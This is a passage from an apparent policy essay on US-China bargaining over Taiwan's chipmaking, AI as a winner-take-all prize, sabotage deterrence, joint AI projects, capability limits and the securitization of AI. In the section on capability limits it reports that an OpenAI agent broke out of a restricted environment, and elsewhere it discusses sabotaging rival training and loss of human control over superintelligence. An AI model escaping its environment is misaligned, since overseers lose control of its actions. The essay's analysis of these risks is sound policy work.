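Most of these chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts the company's share of the most advanced chips at over 90%. Other estimates are lower because they define "advanced" more broadly. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), gives Taiwan 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts logic chips from all generations labelled below 20 nanometres. In September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers of these chips a month, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China.

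Artificial intelligence depends almost completely on Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the specialised chips behind every leading AI product. AI takes up just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and analysts quoted by The Decoder expect that share to reach 86% in 2027. TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but these were processors for laptops and phones.

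TSMC is building a second base in Arizona. The table combines the timetable in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) with Chen's July report on the fourth factory, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Arizona factory | Technology | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In high-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
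| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | – | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | – | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no production date |

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 American facilities, including packaging plants, according to NIST, a US government agency. President Trump gave a figure of $365 billion at a December ceremony, but the company said its plans had not changed.

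Chip production in Arizona won't replace production in Taiwan soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and memory into one unit. TSMC began early work on an Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. It also has plants in Japan and Germany, but Haver Analytics considers all the overseas factories extensions of a business that keeps its leading research in Taiwan.

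The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, a goal Taiwan has called "impossible", according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The United States will have about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, according to an industry estimate reported by SemiMedia.

### Chips are negotiable even if sovereignty isn't

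Governments already bargain over chips much as they do over other goods. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taipei promised $250 billion in credit to support them. Taiwanese companies that produce enough there can avoid some American tariffs. Washington also limits China's supply through export controls, which it can tighten or relax. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia.

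China could even gain control of Taiwan's chip factories without gaining sovereignty over the island. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing disrupts Taiwan's air and sea traffic until TSMC's share price collapses, then offers to buy 51% of the company and protect the traffic from then on.

Beijing probably wouldn't give up its claim to Taiwan in return for chips. China's constitution has called the island sacred territory since 1982, five years before TSMC was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of economic benefit. As evidence, it notes that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign factories, including TSMC's, for their advanced chips. A government planning to seize TSMC's factories would have little reason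 to cut its companies off from them.

Taipei could offer China a guaranteed supply of its best chips if Beijing renounced its claim to Taiwan. Chinese people who hold the claim sacred might take this as an insult, like the people offered money in the experiments on Israelis and Palestinians. No published experiment seems to have tested an offer of chips, so this is an inference from other disputes. Taipei would also need Washington's consent, because the factories use American technology, and Beijing would have to trust both governments to keep supplying the chips after it gave up its claim.

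Chips might still buy something smaller, such as fewer military exercises or the resumption of official talks. Neither would require Beijing to renounce sovereignty.

Sovereignty over Taiwan would not necessarily give China the island's chips. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if the island came under Chinese control, even peacefully.

### What a war would cost

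Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year. It also modelled a blockade of the island without a war. The table shows how much each economy would shrink.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

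South Korea would lose 23% in a war and Japan 14.7%. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) also predicts that a crisis over Taiwan would be much more costly than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

The war estimate includes the effects of blocked shipping, a complete halt to trade between the United States and China, and a financial shock, so it doesn't measure the value of the chips alone. The blockade estimate is a better guide to their value because most of the loss comes from missing chips.

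Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The 40% loss for Taiwan is based on other modern conflicts rather than the model. Bloomberg Economics assumes that each crisis lasts a year, although it thinks a war might plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner. It also assumes that output of products that need chips falls by the same percentage as chip supplies. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world over 15% of its output. An earlier estimate of about $10 trillion, in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, also came from Bloomberg Economics, so the similar totals are not independent confirmation.

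### Does a silicon shield exist?

The idea that these losses protect Taiwan is called the silicon shield. According to Defense Priorities, Taiwanese leaders sometimes claim that dependence on the island's chips deters China from invading and ensures that the United States will help defend Taiwan.

The worked example can show how chips might affect the bargaining range. China is side A, and the United States and Taiwan together are side B. The numbers are made up, so only the direction of each change matters.

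| Situation | Least that China accepts | Most that the other side concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan has no chip industry | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| War stops the factories, costing each side another 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Export controls have removed China's extra loss | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Relocation has removed the other side's extra loss too | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The factories keep working and are worth 0.1 to whoever holds them | 0.56 | 0.76 |

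The shield widens the bargaining range because both sides would lose more from war. Suppose China values the present arrangement, in which Taiwan governs itself but doesn't formally declare independence, at 0.47. Beijing prefers this to war in the second row but not in the third, where a concession worth 0.03 could keep the peace unless Beijing insisted on full sovereignty. The factories can therefore help preserve the present arrangement without bringing a final settlement any closer.

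In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Pham and Scholten compared international crises and found that trade in goods made across many countries tended to prevent escalation. They argue that this kind of trade deters conquest because an invader can't seize the suppliers abroad. But a comparison of crises can't show whether chips prevent crises from starting, and it is weak evidence about Taiwan's chip industry in particular. Trade doesn't guarantee peace, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite its energy exports to Europe. China also refrained from invading Taiwan for decades before the island dominated chipmaking.

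The belief that its chip factories deter China may make Taiwan easier to attack. The think tank Defense Priorities says this belief has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. If so, the factories make war more damaging to China but also improve China's chance of winning.

### Could China use captured factories?

The factories would make an invasion more attractive if China could capture them and keep them running. In the last row of the table, China has a 60% chance of gaining an asset worth 0.1, and the other side has the same chance of losing it. This moves the range by 0.06 in China's favour but doesn't narrow it, because the war transfers the factories without destroying them. The present arrangement would still be worth 0.47 to China, which would fall further short of what China could expect from fighting.

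China probably couldn't keep Taiwan's most advanced factories running for long if it captured them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need to print the smallest circuit patterns. Much of the design software comes from the United States, and many of the specialised chemicals from Japan. Taiwan's security chief, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that a captured "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs. Taiwan has an obvious interest in persuading Beijing of this, but the factories do depend on foreign suppliers. In 2026 the Iran war restricted supplies of helium, which chip factories need, by stopping production in Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's supply.

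Fighting could also damage the factories, even if China tried to spare them, and engineers might refuse to work. The evidence that TSMC needs foreign equipment is strong, but the prediction that captured factories would soon stop is an inference. Probably nobody outside the company knows how long the factories could run on spare parts, or how many staff would cooperate with an occupier. China already supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, two important materials. It may also learn to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines, though Pham and Scholten cite assessments that it won't have a working one before 2030.

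Some American analysts wanted to make sure that China couldn't use the factories. In 2021, McKinney and a colleague proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip machinery if China invaded, as he recalls in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). If the threat worked, it would replace the last row of the table with something closer to the second. But an invaded Taiwan might not want to destroy its most valuable industry, so Beijing could doubt the threat. A Council on Foreign Relations article calls such threats unnecessary and counterproductive. They would add little if the factories couldn't run without foreign help anyway.

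### Do export controls weaken the shield?

American export controls keep many of the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China, so China has less to lose if Taiwan's chip production stops. Pham and Scholten argue that the controls also push China to build its own supply chain, which would reduce its losses further. China's possible ban on using foreign factories would have the same effect. The possible ban is evidence against the theory that Beijing wants to capture TSMC, but it also suggests that China's reliance on Taiwan's chips may be less of a deterrent to attack than it was.

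China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's factories stopped. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China's economy shrinks nearly three times as much as the American economy. Even with the controls on advanced AI chips, China's manufacturers need large numbers of ordinary chips for products such as cars and household electronics. However, the model uses trade data from 2022, the year the Biden administration introduced its broadest controls, so it may overstate how much China depends on Taiwan now.

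Beijing might also care about American losses. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might attack Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips. China wouldn't need to run the factories to do this. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present no evidence that Chinese leaders have such a plan, and they expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan.

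### Does moving factories abroad make war more likely?

Moving chip factories to the United States reduces what the country would lose from a war. In the bargaining model, this by itself makes it less willing to concede. But people usually worry that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories once it had its own, and Beijing might then expect a better chance of winning. If that chance rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the least Beijing would accept would rise by 0.1, twice the effect of the export controls in the table.

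It is unclear whether chips would motivate Americans to fight. In a poll reported by Taiwan News, 71% of Americans agreed that Taiwan's importance as a chipmaker was a reason to defend it. Two survey experiments in *Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025) found that a country's advanced chip industry significantly increased Americans' support for intervention during a severe shortage, but that the effect diminished once supplies stabilised. Whether the country was a democracy affected support more consistently. Support also rose if the country built advanced chip plants in the United States, perhaps because respondents saw it as a fair partner. This suggests that TSMC's investment in Arizona could strengthen public support for Taiwan, though presidents don't necessarily follow public opinion.

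An American president would also have to consider whether intervention could save the factories. Dependence on the chips is a strong reason for the United States to prevent a war, but it would be a weaker reason to join one if the first days of fighting had already shut the factories down for good.

Pham and Scholten support building some factories in Arizona, but not trying to move the entire supply chain to the United States. The Arizona factories give America a reserve supply while leaving it dependent on its allies. Moving the entire chain would remove much of America's interest in protecting those allies. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States.

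The period when the United States is reducing its dependence on Taiwan's chips may be more dangerous than the time before or after it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Beijing wanted to slow American AI by stopping Taiwan's factories, it would have reason to act before factories in Arizona could replace them, which they don't expect before 2030. Moving production faster would shorten this period, but Beijing could also see it as a reason to act sooner.

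## Is control over the first transformative AI systems an indivisible prize?

Some politicians, researchers and AI executives think that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will dominate all the others. If they are right, second place is worth very little, and the United States and China are competing for a prize they can't divide. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Most writing on the question concerns an extreme form, superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built superintelligence, so people on both sides of the debate rely mostly on reasoning and analogy.

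### Why the winner might take everything

The argument starts with AI that does AI research. Better systems would help design still better ones, so progress would speed up, perhaps dramatically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a country six months behind would lack what now takes five years to develop, even if its delay in months had not grown.

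The leader would then use its better AI to develop better weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could wreck a rival's infrastructure, for example by cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through, so other states would keep only what the leader allowed.

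As with the Spanish throne, a state either has a monopoly on the first transformative AI systems or it doesn't, so the side that expects to lose prefers to fight while it still can.

Several advocates of this view conclude that their own country must win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "the free world must prevail". The same year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people in all areas. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, think racing is a mistake and that China does not yet appear determined to race. The statements are good evidence that influential Americans believe in a single winner, but people who want money or looser rules for AI have reason to exaggerate the stakes.

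### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a monopoly is possible but think that an attempt to get one would fail because rivals would act to stop it first. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

A government worried about a rival's project would start with espionage. It could then use insiders to tamper with the training data, or hackers to secretly degrade the training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would find it difficult to protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

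They believe this threat already exists and could delay superintelligence for as long as governments recognise it. To keep it stable, they recommend placing data centres far from cities, agreeing on which kinds of attack count as escalation, and allowing inspections so that nobody sabotages an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

The threat depends on how much a rival fears it would lose. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the argument's premises. The first is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. A Chinese leader who expects a milder outcome has much less reason to risk a war.

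Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. But AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong, so a government could attack a project that posed no threat or overlook one that did.

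The bargaining model also suggests that a state that would lose little by carrying out sabotage has less reason to hold back, even though its threat is more believable. If B's losses from fighting fall from 0.1 to 0.02, the least it will accept rises from 0.3 to 0.38, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12.

### What can the two sides share?

Unlike a throne, an AI system is at its core a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Two governments could therefore each have the whole system. They couldn't both have sole control of it, but that is true of anything, including a province. The prize is indivisible only if each government wants to be the only one that has it.

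Governments could also share the things that make a powerful AI system worth having, though the stronger side could take back shares of some more easily than others.

| What they share | How they might do it | How B could lose its share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A pays B, or supplies new medicines and technology | A stops paying |
| Access | People in B use A's system remotely | A cuts them off |
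| Ownership | B holds shares in the developer | A's government seizes the company |
| Decision rights | Major training needs both governments' consent | A trains a system in secret |
| Computing power | Each side keeps chips on its own territory | A attacks the data centres or withholds newer chips |

Benefits, access and ownership all depend on A's continued cooperation. Chips in B's own territory are more like B's part of a divided province, since A would have to attack to take them back. But the chips lose value as better ones appear, so B would need a continuing supply.

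Second place might also be safer than the winner-takes-all argument implies. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AI as capable as people will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A perfect missile defence would also have to be procured and built after it was designed, which gives the other side time to respond.

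LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". The two countries would then be competing for wealth and influence, which they can share. If deterrence doesn't survive, LawAI argues, the danger is grave whoever wins.

### How long do leads last?

Leads among AI developers have been short so far. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Outsiders can't measure the gap exactly, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. OpenAI wrote in September that advanced capabilities would spread beyond a few laboratories and that open models would increasingly approach the frontier. Spies could also shorten a lead, since stealing a file of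 weights is much faster than producing one.

This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly under present conditions. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then amount to several years' worth of weapons development. The follower would still catch up after those months if the leader left it alone, so a lasting monopoly would depend on whether the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime, such as disabling the follower's data centres.

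### The sudden loss of bargaining power

War might break out even if the gains from AI were perfectly divisible. Suppose A promises B 40% of all the wealth that AI produces, but is about to build a system that will leave B unable to fight back. B then has reason to attack first, as it did when holding the province would have made A much stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues write that leaders may turn to preventive action, and they cite Fearon's 1995 article, which explains preventive war by this kind of commitment problem.

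B could tolerate a small loss of power. If its chance of winning a war fell only from 0.4 to 0.3 and the two sides then settled in the middle of the new bargaining range, B would get 0.3, as much as it could expect from fighting now. A larger drop gives B a reason to fight first, unless A compensates B in advance with something A can't take back.

The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the prize is indivisible, negotiators should look for compensation or for a joint institution that can control the whole prize. (Drawing lots for the right to build first would run into Powell's problem that nobody can make the loser accept the result.) If the problem is a sudden shift in power, they should slow the shift, preserve the weaker side's ability to retaliate, and hand over chips or weights before the stronger side pulls ahead. A single joint project makes sense for a prize that can't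 be split, but it could be dangerous if the problem is a shift in power, because it puts the most powerful system in one place, where one member might seize it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals after gaining a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very hard if the rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it against them. In the more likely case where rivals are unsure, a little reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. In the example, suppose B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A's system will make B helpless, and expects its usual 0.4 otherwise. If B is certain that A would break its promise once B was helpless, waiting is worth 0.2 to B and fighting 0.3, so B attacks. B would wait if it thought the chance of A keeping its promise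 in that case was just over 50%.

Some analysts think uncertainty is the bigger danger. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that miscalculation is most likely during a long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, so faster development could make relations more stable. Her argument fits cases where states fight because they misjudge each other's strength. But if they fight because one of them is about to become helpless, faster development would leave less time to arrange any protection. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, warns that speed is already leading developers to cut corners.

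### When the race could destroy the prize

States might also agree to hold back because they could all lose control of a superintelligent system. Suppose a race between states A and B has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each side loses 1. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser nothing, and A has a 60% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28 to A and 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.12 to B. If they could avoid the catastrophe by developing AI slowly together, they would have 1 to share, and many divisions would leave both better off than racing would.

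A mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the related conclusion that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. But they think that no realistic commitment can change the incentives of a state that believes its survival is at stake.

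Both claims can be true. If each side already prefers mutual restraint, a treaty only has to convince each that the other has stopped, so inspection matters more than penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about a voluntary halt because governments have no established way to verify one and because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban. The argument also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, racing is worth about 0.58 to A and 0.39 to B, and they have almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

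### Does abundance make sharing easier?

In a 2024 essay on "Paretotopian" goals, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could produce so much wealth that sharing it would be more attractive than fighting over it. Each side would gain far more from reaching this abundance safely than from fighting for a larger share. Someone who can already afford almost everything also has little use for twice as much.

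This is the reverse of a stake that divides badly. Suppose a share *x* of the wealth is worth the square root of *x*, so half the wealth is worth 71% as much as all of it. A, which expects 0.5 from war, would accept any share above 25%, and B, which expects 0.3, would accept any share above 9%. That leaves 66% of the wealth to bargain over, compared with 20% in the original example.

The calculation assumes that the two sides want AI for what it can produce. Power is different, because making both sides ten times richer doesn't change which of them can threaten the other. Suppose the prize is sole control, worth 1. A is about to get it, but B has a 0.4 chance of taking it by war. Suppose also that no amount of wealth is worth more than 0.2 to B.

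| | Before abundance | After abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of war to B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of war to B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Most that any payment is worth to B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Can A buy peace? | No | Yes, with a payment worth 0.1 to 0.2 |

In this example, abundance helps by giving B more to lose. The payment is worth no more to B, however rich A becomes.

The extra cost of war has to come from something other than the wealth in the payment, or we would count the same wealth twice. If abundance gave B only wealth, it would be worth at most 0.2 in total, and B would fight because war would give it 0.3. But if AI also brought much longer and healthier lives, people in B might be more reluctant to risk them. AI could also raise the cost of war by making weapons more destructive.

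B must also trust A to keep paying. If the payment is worth 0.2 and B gets nothing when A breaks its promise, B accepts only if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to keep the promise. Abundance might help, since A would give up very little by keeping its promise, but it doesn't give B any way to enforce the promise.

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal rejects the premise in the paper *The mirage of abundance*, which argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Some goods would certainly remain scarce, since there is only one Jerusalem and only one country can be the most powerful. Drexler's argument seems strongest for disputes over resources and weakest for those in which each side mainly fears the other.

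### Joint projects and shared benefits

States could share control by building the most advanced AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", an international consortium named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. They compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

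A joint project would divide decision rights among its members, and all of them could use the results. But the members would have to enforce the rules against one another, and the country hosting the data centre could take it over. Members could reduce the risk of a takeover by spreading the chips across several countries, so that no single site could run the system.

They could also install joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the ways to make mutual sabotage safer. An off-switch gives B a veto it can use without A's permission and without bombing anything. It protects B only while A can't remove it or move the work elsewhere, so B would still need inspectors.

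Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will eventually give way to slow development of superintelligence under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. The parties would mostly be dividing wealth. During the standoff, the threat of sabotage could enforce the agreement, but that threat might disappear once a superintelligent system could defend its owner.

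Their proposal for sharing wealth within a country suggests a partial answer. They warn that governments could later withhold payments to citizens, so they propose instead giving each person a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or lease out. States could hold such keys too. A would find it harder to ignore B if part of A's computing power stopped working without B's consent, though A might find a way to bypass this restriction.

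### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

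The measure they suggest is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

A capability limit addresses the sudden shift in power by stopping the leader from getting further ahead, but it doesn't divide the prize. If a rival is six months behind when the leader reaches the limit, the two could be level about six months later. The leader loses the most from the limit, so it has a reason to cheat. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted environment, which it says came "at a real competitive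 cost".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI had just published figures useful to its competitors, but without a stated limit or anyone to check compliance, it would be hard to show that a company had broken the agreement.

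Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight, but he objected to a limit on perplexity, which covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for things like solving science problems and writing working code. Kaplan argued that a perplexity limit would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

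OpenAI's scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. He adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into fragments differently and train on different data. A company accused of exceeding the limit could dispute the measurement.

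A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on everything it didn't cover.

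Outside checks are more developed than penalties. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. His principles, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development.

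A government could enforce such a law against companies on its own territory, but neither the United States nor China can use its laws to stop developers in the other country. If only one country adopted the limits, they could speed up the shift in power that its government feared. An agreement between the two would need inspectors that both would admit, and the limit would have to be low enough for the inspectors to discover a breach while the other side was still able to respond.

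## Does treating AI as a security emergency remove it from ordinary bargaining?

Before the United States and China could send inspectors to each other's AI companies, both would have to accept that AI is open to negotiation. Leaders in both countries often present AI as a matter of national security, and some speak as if the nation's survival depended on it. Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies taking it out of normal politics. Securitization has so far helped keep the most advanced American chips out of negotiations, but the two governments have traded several other measures they had also justified on security grounds.

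### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An attempt at securitization begins when someone with authority, usually a political leader, says that the nation or something else of great value won't survive unless the government acts quickly. It succeeds if the audience that matters, such as voters, legislators or generals, accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would otherwise resist, like secrecy, emergency powers or bans on trade. Success doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. Later scholars added that officials can achieve much the same through routine work like surveillance and licensing, without a dramatic speech.

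Securitized and sacred issues can look alike because both lead people to refuse attractive offers, but for different reasons. A person who holds Jerusalem sacred would refuse to sell it even if the sale posed no danger. A minister who bans chip exports does so on the claim that selling the chips would be dangerous. If the danger passes, or the buyer offers something that makes the country safer overall, the minister can lift the ban without betraying a principle.

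Governments can also end emergencies. In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, so that he could restrict American investment in them. Under American law, such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

### AI as a security issue in Washington and Beijing

In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the best AI chips and the machines for making them. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

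China's 2017 AI plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the party's Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI and build early-warning systems for its risks. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government uses security language to mobilise local governments, companies, researchers and the public, which would make the people who have to carry out the plan its main audience.

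| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Presidents, security officials and AI companies | Xi and the central government |
| What they say is at risk | Military and economic leadership | Technological independence and political stability |
| Who has to accept it | Congress, courts, voters and companies that lose sales | Local governments, companies and researchers |
| What followed | Limits on exports and investment | Drives for domestic chips, and draft limits on AI exports |

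American companies have their own reasons to talk about security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, draws on their submissions to the White House before the AI Action Plan. It argues that equating AI leadership with national security turns policy choices that have several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival", which makes regulation very hard to defend. Companies can also use security to argue for open trade. Amazon told the government that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

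Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They used semantic network analysis, which maps how concepts connect in a text. All three governments wrote about safety, risk and accountability, but in different contexts. American texts treated AI as a system to optimise, mostly through markets; European texts treated it as a product to certify; and Chinese texts treated it as infrastructure that the state manages along with the rest of society. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree on the word "safety" and expect different things from it.

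These findings also count against the idea that both governments discuss AI mainly as a question of survival. But policy documents may use calmer language than speeches, and a map of concepts can't show whether audiences accepted a claim or what they then tolerated.

An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), compiled public statements from people in both countries who were concerned about dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Because the study looked specifically for statements about extreme risks, it can't show how common they are compared with statements about beating the other country.

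### Controls that became bargaining items

The American record since 2025 is mostly evidence that securitization does not remove AI from bargaining. If it did, governments would refuse to trade their AI controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it reversed the decision, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By December Trump was willing to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

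The two countries also traded security measures directly. In late September 2025, Washington extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, also citing national security. Under a deal reached within about a month of the American rule, Washington would delay enforcing the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China commits to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. Beijing announced only a one-year suspension of the newest ones.

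The security concerns may still have been sincere. A government can believe a sale is dangerous and still think losing its supply of rare earths is worse. It may also introduce some controls partly to have something to give up later.

The United States has kept its best chips out of its bargaining with China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the H200, which he calls a second-tier chip, is still the most advanced China can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, his administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and some other countries must now identify their end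 users. Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also face extra licensing requirements.

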